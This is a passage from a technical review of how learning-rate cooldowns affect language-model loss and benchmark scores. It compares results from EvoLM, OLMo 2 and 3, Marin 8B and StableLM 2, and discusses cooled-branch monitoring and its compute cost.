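Many studies use checkpoints from one long run in place of models trained on less text. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this practice with one-billion-parameter models. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with its own complete learning-rate decay, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They measured each model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 worked examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

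| Accuracy (%) | 20B tokens, checkpoint | 20B tokens, complete run | 40B tokens, checkpoint | 40B tokens, complete run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice average | 46.07 | 46.43 | 49.06 | 49.38 |
| MATH Level 1, single answer | 2.52 | 2.75 | 1.37 | 2.97 |
| MATH Level 1, any of 16 answers correct | 11.44 | 17.85 | 9.38 | 17.96 |
| MATH Level 2, single answer | 1.90 | 3.36 | 2.68 | 3.36 |
| MATH Level 2, any of 16 answers correct | 12.64 | 15.10 | 8.72 | 14.88 |

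The complete runs scored higher in every comparison. They led by about a third of a point on multiple-choice tests, and by 2.5 to 8.6 points when the models had 16 attempts at each problem. The single-answer results deserve less weight because Level 1 has only 437 test problems, and the widest margin there, 2.97% against 1.37%, is 13 correct answers against 6.

The trend across checkpoints was also misleading. With 16 attempts, checkpoint scores on both levels fell between 20 and 40 billion tokens, while scores from the complete runs hardly changed. Someone with only the checkpoints might conclude that more pretraining had made the model worse at math.

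These figures combine the annealing gap with other differences between the models. The complete runs were not branches of the long run, so their learning rates differed from its learning rate well before the end. Qi and colleagues also attribute part of the checkpoints' deficit to data repetition, since only the complete runs had repeated data. A twin branch would have removed both differences. The math results also depend on how each model responded to fine-tuning. The experiment supports Qi and colleagues' warning against treating such checkpoints as finished small models, but it can't show how much of the deficit a cooldown would have removed.

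### How the choice of cooldown changes the result

A measured gap depends on how well the cooldown was done. In a 124-million-parameter model, Hägele and colleagues found that a cooldown overtook the cosine schedule when it lasted between 10% and 20% of the run. In a longer run of 200,000 steps with a 210-million-parameter model, a cooldown of 10,000 steps, or 5% of the run, almost matched cosine. The number of steps thus seems to matter more than the share of the run, which makes sense if the bouncing needs a certain number of steps to die down. Benchmark scores were less sensitive to cooldown length. After 460 billion tokens, their one-billion-parameter model averaged 47.84 with a linear cooldown over 5% of the run, 47.98 with 10% and 47.92 with 20%.

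Too short a cooldown can put two models in the wrong order. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained two models of 135 million weights, one with weight decay and one without. Weight decay kept the effective learning rate higher during the stable phase, which should speed up progress but add noise. The model with weight decay finished with the higher loss when the cooldown took up 10% of the run, but with the lower loss when it took up 30%. Theory allows two models to swap ranks between their raw and cooled losses, and this experiment shows that they can also swap between a short cooldown and a long one.

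Dremov, Hägele and colleagues varied the shape of the decay in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*. They trained a 210-million-weight model on 2.7 billion tokens, then gave copies of that checkpoint many different cooldowns, most of them ending at 3.4 billion tokens. All the cooldowns took the learning rate to zero, but they ended at different perplexities. The two best shapes were the square-root curve and a straight line that starts with an immediate drop to 70% of the peak rate.

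To explain the differences, Dremov and colleagues repeated each cooldown with the same data in different orders and averaged the weights of the resulting models. They then split the excess loss over a reference, an average of models trained for longer on the same data, into two parts:

- bias = loss of the averaged model − loss of the reference
- variance = mean loss of the individual models − loss of the averaged model

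Cooldown shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had low bias but high variance. In terms of the valley, they took the model further downstream but left it less time to settle. The best shapes had the lowest sum of bias and variance.

The optimizer's settings mattered about as much as the shape of the cooldown. Two numbers, β₁ and β₂, determine how quickly Adam's running averages discount old gradients. At the usual 0.9 and 0.95, a gradient loses half its weight after about 7 and 14 steps. Dremov and colleagues raised them to about 0.97 and 0.985, which lengthens the half-lives to about 22 and 45 steps. With these higher settings, the worst shape reached almost the same perplexity as the best shape at the usual settings. Resetting the averages at the start of the cooldown made the square-root shape slightly worse. An outsider who cools a released checkpoint without its saved optimizer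 state may therefore find a slightly smaller gap than the developer would.

These experiments measured only loss, but the shape of the cooldown also affected benchmark scores in a model with far more training. *WSM* (2025) reports cooldowns of 100 billion tokens from a checkpoint of Ling-lite, a language model that had already trained on 7 trillion tokens. Each cooldown used the same data and lowered the learning rate to zero, and the square-root curve gave the best scores.

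### Whether to anneal all the way to zero

Decaying the learning rate all the way to zero usually gives a slightly lower loss than stopping above zero. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found a higher loss whenever the schedule stopped above zero. In eight of the nine pretraining comparisons by Yano and colleagues, the model annealed to zero had a lower loss than the one that stopped at a tenth of the peak, by at most 0.012, and the ninth was a tie.

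Hägele and colleagues suspected that their cosine run to zero had the lower benchmark average because the model stopped improving too early. Their other results give little support for a general rule that decaying the learning rate to zero lowers benchmark scores. The square-root cooldown also ended at zero but scored almost the same as the cosine run that stopped at a tenth of the peak learning rate (46.23 against 46.26). After 460 billion tokens, the cosine run to zero had the highest average of all the runs they compared, 48.03. They capped large benchmarks at 1,000 questions, so the original difference of 0.38 points may well be noise.

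Yano and colleagues saw a larger drop with a cosine schedule, where their 1B model's average score fell from 59.6 to 57.2. Nearly all of that drop came from BoolQ, where the score fell from 66.5 to 50.7. About 62% of the correct answers on BoolQ are "yes", so the model did worse than if it had always answered "yes". It had probably shifted towards answering "no" rather than become worse at reading. With a linear schedule, decaying the learning rate to zero raised the 1B model's average by 2.0 points.

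### Whether a cooldown reveals or teaches

According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), annealing reveals true progress that the loss had not captured. A competing explanation is that the model learns things during the cooldown that it could not learn at the high learning rate. The extra text alone doesn't account for the improvement, because a twin branch that trains on the same text without a cooldown still does worse. But this comparison can't rule out that the model learns more from the same text when the steps are small.

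The timing of the drop in loss favors the explanation that a cooldown mainly reveals what the model had already learned. Dremov and colleagues found that perplexity closely followed the learning rate, whatever the shape of the cooldown. Halfway through, the rate is still at 75% of its peak with the shape 1 − x², where x is the fraction of the cooldown completed, but at only 29% with 1 − √x. If the improvement came mainly from learning at low rates, perplexity should fall gradually once the rate is low, rather than along with the rate. But perplexity can't depend only on the current rate, because cooldowns to zero ended at different values.

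The reversal that Liu, Zheng and colleagues observed is also consistent with the cooldown revealing earlier gains. They interpret it as a gain from the stable phase that becomes visible only after a long cooldown. But weight decay stayed on throughout, so it may also have helped during the cooldown.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured the loss of finished 610-million-parameter models on each of their training batches, in training order. A low loss on a batch means that the model retained that text well. The researchers then trained ten models for each learning-rate schedule, placing 5 billion tokens of high-quality text in a different tenth of each run. This text helped most when placed where the re-evaluated loss was lowest, rather than in the low-learning-rate stretch where the training loss fell fastest.

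Dremov and colleagues saw something similar in their models. The raw checkpoint predicted the most recent batches best, but after the cooldown the model no longer had this advantage on the very last batches, which it saw when the learning rate was close to zero. Since the model retains so little of the text from the end of the cooldown, it probably isn't learning much of that text's content. It could still be making better use of older knowledge, which these measurements would not detect.

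Gradients are harder to interpret. In a 200-million-weight model, Hu and colleagues found that the gradients of consecutive steps mostly pointed in similar directions once the cooldown began. Dremov and colleagues compared each gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones and saw the agreement rise from negative to slightly positive. We would expect negative agreement if the model were bouncing between the valley walls, because each step would undo part of the previous one. Positive agreement means the model is moving steadily, but it could be sinking towards the river or moving in a new direction that it could not follow with large steps.

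Every 1,000 steps of the cooldown, Dremov and colleagues also trained a simple linear readout on the output of each layer to predict the next token. These predictions improved throughout the cooldown, most of all in the last layers, so the cooldown changes more than the final conversion into probabilities. Dremov and colleagues drew no conclusion about the mechanism, since less noise in the weights and new learning would both improve the readouts.

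Averaging the weights of several raw checkpoints is a more direct test, because it removes much of the noise without further training. When Hägele and colleagues averaged checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase of a 210-million-parameter model, the loss fell considerably but stayed above that of the cooled model. At least the part of the improvement that averaging achieved was therefore already present in the raw checkpoints. The remaining gap could be due to noise that averaging failed to remove, or to something the model learned during the cooldown.

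## What developers' own training runs show

In the controlled experiments, a cooldown lowered the loss by about 0.05 to 0.11 nats but barely changed average benchmark scores. Developers' models often gain much more on benchmarks during cooldown. One small model went from 30% to nearly 40% on MMLU and more than doubled its score on grade-school math.

Such figures come from full-size runs on trillions of tokens, so they show how far a score taken before the cooldown can fall below the finished model's score. But each developer trained one model once, and most changed the training text at the same time as the learning rate. A jump in score therefore has several possible causes, and only an extra comparison run can separate them.

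### Marin 8B, cooled twice

Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, published a retrospective on an eight-billion-parameter model trained on about 12.7 trillion tokens. The team improvised the schedule as hardware and text became available, so the run has two long cooldowns, with the learning rate raised again between them.

| Tokens (trillions) | Learning rate | Text | Result |
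|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.7 | 1 × 10⁻³, with frequent short decays | Web text, some code and math | Loss falls during the decays |
| 2.7 to 3.78 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | Same | No long cooldown yet |
| 3.78 to 4.78 | Falls to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Stricter selection of web text, plus papers and math | MMLU 65.3, GSM8K 50.9 |
| 4.78 to 11.1 | Back to 1.7 × 10⁻³ | New web text and code | Loss jumps, then settles |
| 11.1 to 12.7 | Falls to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, then stays there | 70% the same web text, 30% higher-quality sources | MMLU 67.6, GSM8K 61.3 |

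In the first stage, the team lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps out of every 10,000 to check the model's progress. After 200,000 steps, an engineer worried that the losses on test text were hardly improving, and the team switched to lowering the rate for 2,000 steps out of every 20,000. The loss then dropped on text that resembled the training data. The share of steps spent at a lowered rate was the same, so the shorter decays had probably been too brief to show the model's progress.

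On some other test sets, including posts from Reddit and 4chan, the loss went up. Marin traced the increase to a space at the end of those test texts. The training texts didn't end with a space, so the better-cooled model gave it a lower probability. A cooldown can therefore raise the loss on text that differs from the training data, even if the difference is trivial.

From the second stage on, the team also kept a running average of the weights, to which each new step contributed 0.5%. The averaged model had a lower loss than the raw one. On C4, a collection of web text, the difference was steady at about 0.015 bits per byte in the second stage and 0.017 in the fourth. If a token averages 4.5 bytes, these figures equal 0.047 and 0.053 nats per token. Fully annealing the model would probably have lowered the loss more, because such a short average removes only some of the noise.

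The team had not expected the gap to be so stable, but the valley formula predicts a constant gap when the learning rate and batch size are constant. Marin concluded that the team had learned little from tracking the average, because they already knew that a cooldown offered "some easy performance to be had whenever we want it."

The first long cooldown began when the original text was running low. The cooled model did well on MMLU, but its loss on C4 rose sharply as the learning rate fell. The second cooldown used different web text, and the loss on C4 fell a lot. The Marin team suspects that the text in the first cooldown was formatted less like C4. The learning rate fell at least tenfold both times, so the choice of text was probably enough to reverse the direction of the loss curve.

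Between the cooldowns, the team raised the learning rate back to its peak within 2,000 steps and expected a large spike in the loss. The loss jumped, then settled slightly below its level before the cooldown. In the valley picture, the model climbed back up the hillsides but kept the distance it had traveled downstream. However, the run had also switched to new text, so the two loss levels are hard to compare.

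The end of the run is better evidence because less changed. After the second cooldown, the team trained on about 300 billion more tokens, with the learning rate fixed at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the other settings as before. The loss had been falling steadily, but its slope flattened sharply once the rate was constant. The Marin team interprets this as support for the valley picture, since holding the rate constant doesn't reduce the bouncing any further.

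The team also found that a cooldown can go wrong. The first cooldown ended at a learning rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than half the peak rate of the similar-sized OLMo 2 7B. When the team lowered the rate by another factor of ten, hoping to make the model easier to fine-tune, the training loss slowly rose. The weights of the output layer, which gives each possible next token a score, were growing out of control. A small penalty on large scores fixed the problem. Measurements based on the faulty cooldown would have underestimated the annealing gap.

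Marin's retrospective gives benchmark scores only for cooled checkpoints, so it doesn't show how much cooldown changes those scores. Other models have scores from both before and after cooldown.

### StableLM 2 before and after its cooldown

Stability AI trained StableLM 2 1.6B on about 2 trillion tokens and released both the final model and a checkpoint from just before the cooldown. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow and colleagues, 2024) gives benchmark scores only for the final model. Scores for the pre-cooldown checkpoint come from a Hugging Face post by siqi-zz, *Big difference between the before-cooldown-ckpt and the final checkpoint*.

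| Test | Before cooldown (siqi-zz) | Final model (siqi-zz) | Final model (Stability AI) | Gain (siqi-zz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.0 | 39.8 | 38.9 | +9.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.35 | 17.29 | 17.4 | +9.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.4 | 43.52 | 43.3 | +5.1 |
| HellaSwag | 67.59 | 70.3 | 70.5 | +2.7 |
| WinoGrande | 61.96 | 64.17 | 64.6 | +2.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 34.9 | 36.61 | 36.8 | +1.7 |

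The two sets of scores for the final model agree to within a point on every test, so siqi-zz's method was probably sound, but the scores before the cooldown come from only one user's test. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, the model went from 97 correct answers to 228, a far larger gain than chance would explain. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, its margin over guessing roughly tripled.

The earlier checkpoint was already partly annealed, because its learning rate had been falling for most of the run, first along a cosine and then along an inverse square-root curve. The rate was down to roughly a fifth of its peak when the cooldown began, according to Bellagente and colleagues' formula and assuming the cosine's minimum was close to zero.

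The cooldown was also very long, at 80,000 steps and about 670 billion tokens, a third of the run. The final model had therefore trained on about 50% more text than the earlier checkpoint, and some of the gain must come from that extra training. siqi-zz asked whether the developer had used a special strategy during the cooldown, but Bellagente and colleagues describe only the falling learning rate and list a single mixture of text for the whole run.

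The gain on HellaSwag equals the 2.7 points that Yano and colleagues measured in their controlled comparison of one-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. They found no gain comparable to the jump on GSM8K.

### Jumps in other open runs

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that scored about 52% on MMLU after 2 trillion tokens, when its learning rate was still about 1 × 10⁻³. Two separate cooldowns from that point, over 200 and 270 billion tokens, raised the score to 62.7% and 63.4% respectively.

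The Allen Institute for AI published scores for four sizes of its OLMo 2 model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). During mid-training, the last stage of the run, the learning rate fell linearly to zero while the model trained on a new mixture of text.

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 26.9 → 44.3 | 67.5 → 69.5 | 3.3 → 43.8 | 31.9 → 43.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.8 → 63.7 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 53.0 → 62.9 |
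| OLMo 2 13B | 63.4 → 67.5 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 58.9 → 68.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 72.9 → 74.9 | 84.2 → 89.7 | 56.2 → 78.8 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

Before mid-training, the 1B model was barely better than guessing on MMLU and could solve almost no GSM8K problems. Someone testing that checkpoint would have concluded that it lacked both abilities, although just 50 billion more tokens of training raised its scores to about 44% on each. Comparing models at different stages is just as risky, because the finished 7B model had a higher average than the 13B model before mid-training.

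The 7B model gained only 3.9 points on MMLU, against about 11 for the model in *DataComp-LM*. The learning rates at the start of the cooldowns may explain part of the difference. The OLMo 2 team stopped a 5-trillion-token cosine schedule at 4 trillion tokens, when the rate was about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 19% of its peak. The *DataComp-LM* model's rate was about 18 times higher, so its weights should have been bouncing around more, leaving more for the cooldown to correct. The comparison is rough because that model's cooldowns were also at least four times as long.

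Developers can tune their final mixture to the benchmarks they report, so a test created later is a useful check. *How2Everything* (2026) introduced a test of how well models write how-to procedures and applied it to old OLMo 2 checkpoints. The 7B model's score rose from 8.84 to 10.43 over the last 186,000 steps of pretraining, then to 22.29 during mid-training, which took only about 12,000 steps per branch. The jump is therefore not limited to the benchmarks the developers were tracking. It could still come from the text added in mid-training, which included instructions and answers from question-and-answer sites.

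*ArchSpace* (2026) reports scores for two models based on the Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3 architectures. After mid-training, the overall score rose from 27.9 to 46.3 for the Qwen3.5-based model and from 26.2 to 40.5 for the Olmo 3-based one. But both models got worse on HellaSwag, the test where cooling most clearly raised scores in the controlled experiments. The new training material may have outweighed any gain from cooling, since mid-training also taught the models to handle much longer passages. The comparison also isn't exact, because the tests after mid-training allowed inputs eight times as long.

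### Better text arrives with the lower learning rate

In most of these runs, the training text changed when the cooldown began, so a jump can combine the effect of the lower learning rate with what the model learned from the new text. Only the first effect means the raw checkpoint was misleading.

The text added in mid-training often resembles the tests. About a fifth of the 100-billion-token mid-training mixture described in *Olmo 3* (2025) was synthetic math, and another 14% was synthetic question-and-answer material. For part of the math, the developers generated 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems that accompany the MATH benchmark.

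In the Olmo 3 team's trials, scores depended heavily on the mixture of training text. A mixture weighted towards question answering led to a math score of 27.5, while one weighted towards math, code and worked reasoning led to 60.8. The second mixture led to a lower score on general questions, 65.9 against 72.5. All these trials included a full cooldown, so the learning rate does not explain the 33-point difference in math.

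Starting from the model after its first cooldown, the Marin team kept the learning rate at its already low value and added synthetic math problems to the training text. The GSM8K score rose from 50.9 to 61.1, almost as high as the final model's score after 8 trillion more tokens and a second cooldown. In *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, a log from the same project, the team admits that its earlier cooldown tests had not carefully controlled for changing the text mid-run. It planned a new comparison that would include a cooldown on the original mixture.

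### Separating the two effects in OLMo 2

The OLMo 2 team ran a comparison of this kind. It took the 7B checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens and cooled several copies for 50 billion tokens each. One copy continued on text from the original pretraining mixture, and the others used different selections of better text. The total gain then splits into two parts:

total gain = (cooled on old text − before) + (cooled on new text − cooled on old text)

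The table applies this to the mixture with better web text, math and instruction data.

| Test | Before | Cooled on old text | Cooled on new text | Gain on old text | Further gain from new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice average | 69.6 | 74.0 | 75.7 | +4.4 | +1.7 |
| MMLU | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.1 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Average of tests with written answers | 63.2 | 64.5 | 70.2 | +1.3 | +5.7 |
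| 200 GSM8K problems | 28.5 | 27.0 | 46.5 | −1.5 | +19.5 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain on multiple-choice questions came without any new kind of text, but none of the gain on GSM8K did. The GSM8K score fell by 1.5 points, which is only three of the 200 problems and well within chance, but an improvement anywhere near the total gain would have been obvious. In another trial, a short cooldown on 576 million tokens, about a third of them math, raised the score on the same problems to 63.5. The jumps in math therefore look mostly like new learning, while the smaller gains on multiple-choice tests look more like an annealing gap.

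The separation isn't complete because the team had no comparison run that continued on the old text at a constant learning rate, so the first part includes some ordinary progress. That progress is probably small, since 50 billion tokens added only about 1% to the training text. The learning rate is a more serious problem. It had already fallen to 19% of its peak, so the gain on old text probably understates what a fully unannealed checkpoint would have gained.

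The second part is also hard to interpret, because a model may learn more from good text when the learning rate is falling than when it is constant. To measure that, the team would have needed a fourth kind of run, with new text and no cooldown. Marin's trial with added math is close to such a run, but its learning rate was constant at a low value rather than a high one.

Even with these limits, the 4.4-point gain on multiple-choice tests is larger than the average gains in Yano and colleagues' experiments, which were at most 2.1 points. But the tests differ, and OLMo 2's required the model to choose from listed options. *Olmo 3* reports that small models often perform no better than chance in that format, so some of the gain may come from improved skill with the format. If StableLM 2 behaved like OLMo 2, cooling could account for some of its gain on MMLU, but its gain on GSM8K more likely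 came from the extra 670 billion tokens.

### Four learning rates with the same result

The OLMo 2 team also tested whether a higher learning rate makes the cooldown more effective, this time without switching to better text. It trained 7B models at peak rates of 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rates gave lower training losses at first, but the lower rates later overtook them. For the two lowest rates, this took more than 200 billion tokens.

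At 300 billion tokens, the team made a copy of each model and gradually lowered its learning rate to zero, a step called a cooldown. All four ended with practically the same training loss, although the loss was slightly higher for the model with the lowest initial learning rate. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, higher learning rates improved the cooldown by exactly as much as they had worsened pretraining. After cooldowns of 50 billion tokens, the models' average scores on nine multiple-choice tests were also close, ranging from 62.5 to 64.1.

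The team repeated the comparison for the two lowest rates after 2 trillion tokens, this time with high-quality text in the cooldown, and the averages were 73.8 and 73.9. The model with the higher rate scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K, which the team treats as a lead for further study. A developer who judged by the raw losses at 300 billion tokens would have preferred the lower learning rates, even though they had produced no better models.

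## Cooled branches as a measuring method

A developer can also follow a single run by splitting off a copy at regular intervals, cooling it as the OLMo 2 team did, and testing it. Each cooled copy shows roughly how good the model would be if training stopped at that point. Cooling the copies takes extra training, and the results are comparable only if every cooldown follows the same recipe.

### The procedure

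1. Save the model's weights, the optimizer state and the position in the training data.
2. Start a second training job from this copy, at the main run's current learning rate and batch size.
3. Lower the learning rate to a chosen final value, over a chosen number of steps and along a chosen curve, while training on the main run's own mixture of text.
4. Measure the cooled model's loss on held-out text and its benchmark scores. Measure the main run too when it reaches the same token count, as the comparison without a cooldown.
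5. Delete the cooled copy, or keep it for later comparisons. The main run continues from its own weights, so the branch has no effect on it.

The optimizer state consists mainly of Adam's two running averages for each weight. Marin stored the weights and averages as 32-bit numbers, which takes 12 bytes per weight, or about 96 gigabytes for a full checkpoint of its eight-billion-parameter model. The team permanently kept one checkpoint every 20,000 steps and deleted those saved in between. A branch can start from any full checkpoint that still exists, even long after the main run has passed it.

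Outsiders can do this too if the developer releases the optimizer state. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of whether one can tell which documents a model trained on, restarted OLMo 2 1B from the checkpoint before its final cooldown. The researchers followed the official data order through all 23,852 steps and replaced only selected passages with their own documents, so the official model could serve as the control.

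A branch shouldn't start just after a spike in the loss. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, cooldowns started there typically ended with a loss at least 0.01 higher. In one small model the difference was 0.02, about a third of a typical annealing gap at that size, though this cooldown was also slightly shorter than the one they compared it with. They recommend waiting until the loss has recovered or going back to a checkpoint from before the spike. When one of their runs spiked after 22.5 billion tokens, they cooled the checkpoint from 22 billion instead.

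### What to hold fixed

The training text can change a reading more than any other setting, as the math scores of OLMo 2 showed. Its format can matter too. The Olmo 3 team ran short cooldowns on example conversations, with and without special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The GSM8K score was 49.4 without the tokens, 46.0 with ordinary text in their place, and 0 with the tokens. The score fell to 0 mainly because the model put the special tokens into its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer read.

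Branches used for tracking should therefore train on the main run's own mixture by default. If a branch trains on the same upcoming text as the main run, the main run serves as the uncooled comparison. When the main run switches to a new mixture, the developer can cool two copies of the same checkpoint, one on each mixture, to see how much of the next change in the readings comes from the text.

The branch should also use the same batch size as the main run. Marin increased its batches from about 12.6 to 16.8 million tokens for the second cooldown, partly to reduce gradient noise. A branch with larger batches would show a lower loss for that reason alone.

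The shape of the cooldown and its final learning rate affect the loss, so they should stay the same throughout the series. Training at the very lowest rates may add nothing. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, notes that the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The developers suspected that the updates had become too small for the numerical precision of the weights, and ended pretraining at a higher rate. In a linear cooldown from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to zero, only the last 0.5% of the steps fall below that level, so a branch would lose little by cooling to zero.

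Branches cooled with the same settings can still score differently. The Olmo 3 team cooled its 32-billion-parameter model twice with different random seeds, then averaged the two sets of weights. On math tests, the averaged model scored 2.9 points higher than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other, so the two runs were 1.3 points apart. They were about 3 points apart on GSM Symbolic, which varies the wording and numbers of grade-school problems. A change of that size between two points in training could therefore be chance. Repeating some branches with a different data order would show how large the noise is for each test.

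### The cost of a series

Suppose a run lasts 10 trillion tokens and the developer starts a branch at every trillion. If each cooldown lasts for 10% of the tokens seen so far, the branches together train on

0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5 trillion tokens

which adds 55% to the run. If each cooldown lasts 100 billion tokens, the branches add only 1 trillion, or 10%. In general, n evenly spaced branches in a run of T tokens add fT(n + 1)/2 tokens if each cooldown lasts a fraction f of the run so far, and nc tokens if each lasts c tokens.

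| Branches in a 10-trillion-token run | Length of each cooldown | Extra tokens | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trillion | 10% of tokens so far | 5.5 trillion | 55% |
| Every trillion | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10% |
| At 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 trillion | 10% of tokens so far | 1.9 trillion | 19% |
| Every trillion, plus second branches at 2 and 8 trillion | 100 billion, and 10% for the second branches | 2 trillion | 20% |

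A developer who plans to stop at 10 trillion tokens needs a final cooldown anyway. If the last 10% branch serves as that cooldown, the monitoring adds 4.5 trillion tokens of training.

Long cooldowns also delay the measurement. If a branch from the 5-trillion-token checkpoint trains as fast as the main run, a 10% cooldown finishes when the main run reaches 5.5 trillion tokens, and a fixed 100-billion-token cooldown when it reaches 5.1 trillion.

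According to *Olmo 3*, annealing at regular intervals is feasible for a 7B model but requires too much computation for a 32B model. The branches take up the same share of the run at both sizes, but each token takes about 4.6 times as much computation in the larger model.

Some developers test the saved checkpoints directly. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for math and web search, describes doing this throughout general pretraining. Math and coding scores rose mostly in certain stretches of the run and fluctuated a lot in the short term. The developers treat the curves only as descriptions of the run. Cooled branches at the start and end of such a stretch would help show whether the model had really improved.

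### What a short cooldown misses

A fixed cooldown of 100 billion tokens is 10% of the run at the 1-trillion mark but 1% at the 10-trillion mark. The later readings would be less reliable if a cooldown needs to be a certain share of the run, but not if it needs a certain number of steps. Small-model experiments by Hägele and colleagues suggest that the number of steps is what matters.

Branches trained on the same number of tokens can still differ in their number of steps. At the three batch sizes Marin used during its run, 100 billion tokens would take about 23,800, 7,900 and 6,000 steps, so the latest branches would have only about a quarter as many steps to settle as the earliest. Keeping the number of steps constant would avoid this, but the latest branches would need about four times as many tokens.

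A longer cooldown raised OLMo 2's benchmark scores only slightly. The OLMo 2 team cooled each of three 7B models twice from the 300-billion-token mark, once for 50 billion tokens and once for 100 billion. The longer cooldown raised the average score on nine tests by 0.4 to 0.7 points, and some of that gain must come from the extra training. Wen and colleagues found almost no difference in loss between cooldowns of 8% and 12% of the run.

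But much shorter cooldowns can mislead, as Marin's did before the team doubled their length. They can also make the worse of two models look better. Short branches are therefore safer for following one run than for choosing between runs with different optimizer settings.

A series of short cooldowns can show the trend well but understate how good the finished model would be. Cooldowns that grow with the run give a closer estimate of the finished model, but their readings may improve partly because later branches get longer cooldowns. To check for either problem, a developer can run a long and a short cooldown from the same checkpoint, once early and once late in the run. If the difference is the same both times, the short cooldowns give the right trend, and adding the difference to their readings corrects the level. The last row of the cost table includes two of these checks, which double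 the compute needed for the short series.

### Continuing from the cooled model

Returning to the raw checkpoint after each branch discards the training done during the cooldown. Wen and colleagues proposed a simplified variant, WSD-S, that keeps it. After each cooldown, the learning rate goes straight back to its peak and training continues from the cooled model, so there is a single training run with a dip in the learning rate at each measurement.

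The tests of WSD-S used models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and measured loss at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. Each cooldown took up about a tenth of the training so far and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. The comparison used a separate cosine run for each of the three lengths, which required 350 billion tokens per model size. The single WSD-S run used 200 billion tokens, and its losses were at most 0.006 higher than those of the cosine runs.

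WSD-S had a smaller advantage over ordinary branching. Ordinary branching takes 53,750 steps in total to produce cooled models at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps, because it discards the first two cooldowns. Wen and colleagues trained models with WSD-S for the same total number of steps. WSD-S reached a lower loss than branching at the end of the run for every model size, and did worse only at the 25,000-step reading of the smallest model.

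This fits the river-valley picture. With the decay curve that Wen and colleagues used, the learning rate during a cooldown averages about 26% of its peak, so the model should still move about a quarter as far downstream as it would at the peak rate. WSD-S keeps this progress, which ordinary branching discards.

Raising the learning rate again can be harmful. Wen and colleagues also trained a 0.6B model on two cosine schedules in a row, each 50 billion tokens long, and its final loss was 0.04 higher than with WSD-S. When they swapped the schedules for the second half of training, the model that had started with WSD-S ended with the lower loss, whichever schedule came second. They suggest that spending too long at low learning rates makes a model less suitable for further training. Frequent or very long cooldowns might therefore harm a WSD-S run, but cooling a branch and then discarding it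 can't harm the main run.

The short decays in the first stage of Marin's run were an example of WSD-S. Doubling their length changed both the readings and the training of the model itself. With separate branches, the team could have tried both lengths on the same checkpoint. WSD-S also leaves no main run to compare with at the same token count, so developers can't separate the effect of the lower learning rate from ordinary progress. It suits a developer who wants usable models at several dates with the least compute, but separate branches give cleaner measurements.

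### Short cooldowns as tests of training data

Developers have more experience using short cooldowns to judge datasets. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta took a half-trained 8B model and lowered its learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens. The candidate dataset made up 30% of the text and the usual mixture the other 70%. Meta found this more efficient than running scaling experiments for every small dataset.

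*Zyda-2* (2024), which introduces a large text dataset, compares the method with training small models from scratch. Its developers cooled a 2.7-billion-parameter model for 40 billion tokens on each candidate dataset. The scores responded more clearly to changes in the data than those of small models, partly because the larger model was already well above chance on MMLU. The developers write that the cooldown takes little more computation than training a small model, but their example of a small model has 300 million parameters and trains on 50 billion tokens. Since computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, the cooldown would take about seven times as much.

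The OLMo 2 team made the tests much shorter and called them microanneals. Each used roughly equal amounts of math and general web text, usually less than 10 billion tokens in total. The 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens altogether, less than three full cooldowns of the 7B model. One pair tested a set of math problems in two formats. With the answers written as code, the score on 200 GSM8K problems fell slightly, from 28.5 before the cooldown to 25.0. With the answers rewritten in ordinary language, it rose to 65.5. The finished model, whose training included the rewritten set, scored 67.5 on the full test, so the short cooldown correctly indicated a very large gain.

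These tests compared a cooled model with an uncooled one, so they couldn't separate the value of the new text from the effect of the cooldown. *Olmo 3* describes an improved version, in which one copy trains on 5 billion tokens of the candidate text and 5 billion of web text, and a control copy trains on 10 billion tokens of web text. Compared with the control, multiple-choice questions written from Reddit discussions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the GSM8K score from 22.4 to 21.2. Like a tracking branch, the control shows what the cooldown achieves without special text.

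The length of the cooldown affected these tests too. When the Olmo 3 team trained on 5 billion tokens of CraneCode, a collection of rewritten Python code, the score on the programming test HumanEval rose by 5.0 points from its level before the cooldown. SwallowCode, the dataset CraneCode imitated, gave a rise of 10.3 points. A test with 12.5 billion tokens of CraneCode gave a rise of 13.5 points, so much of CraneCode's initial shortfall may have come from ending the cooldown too early.

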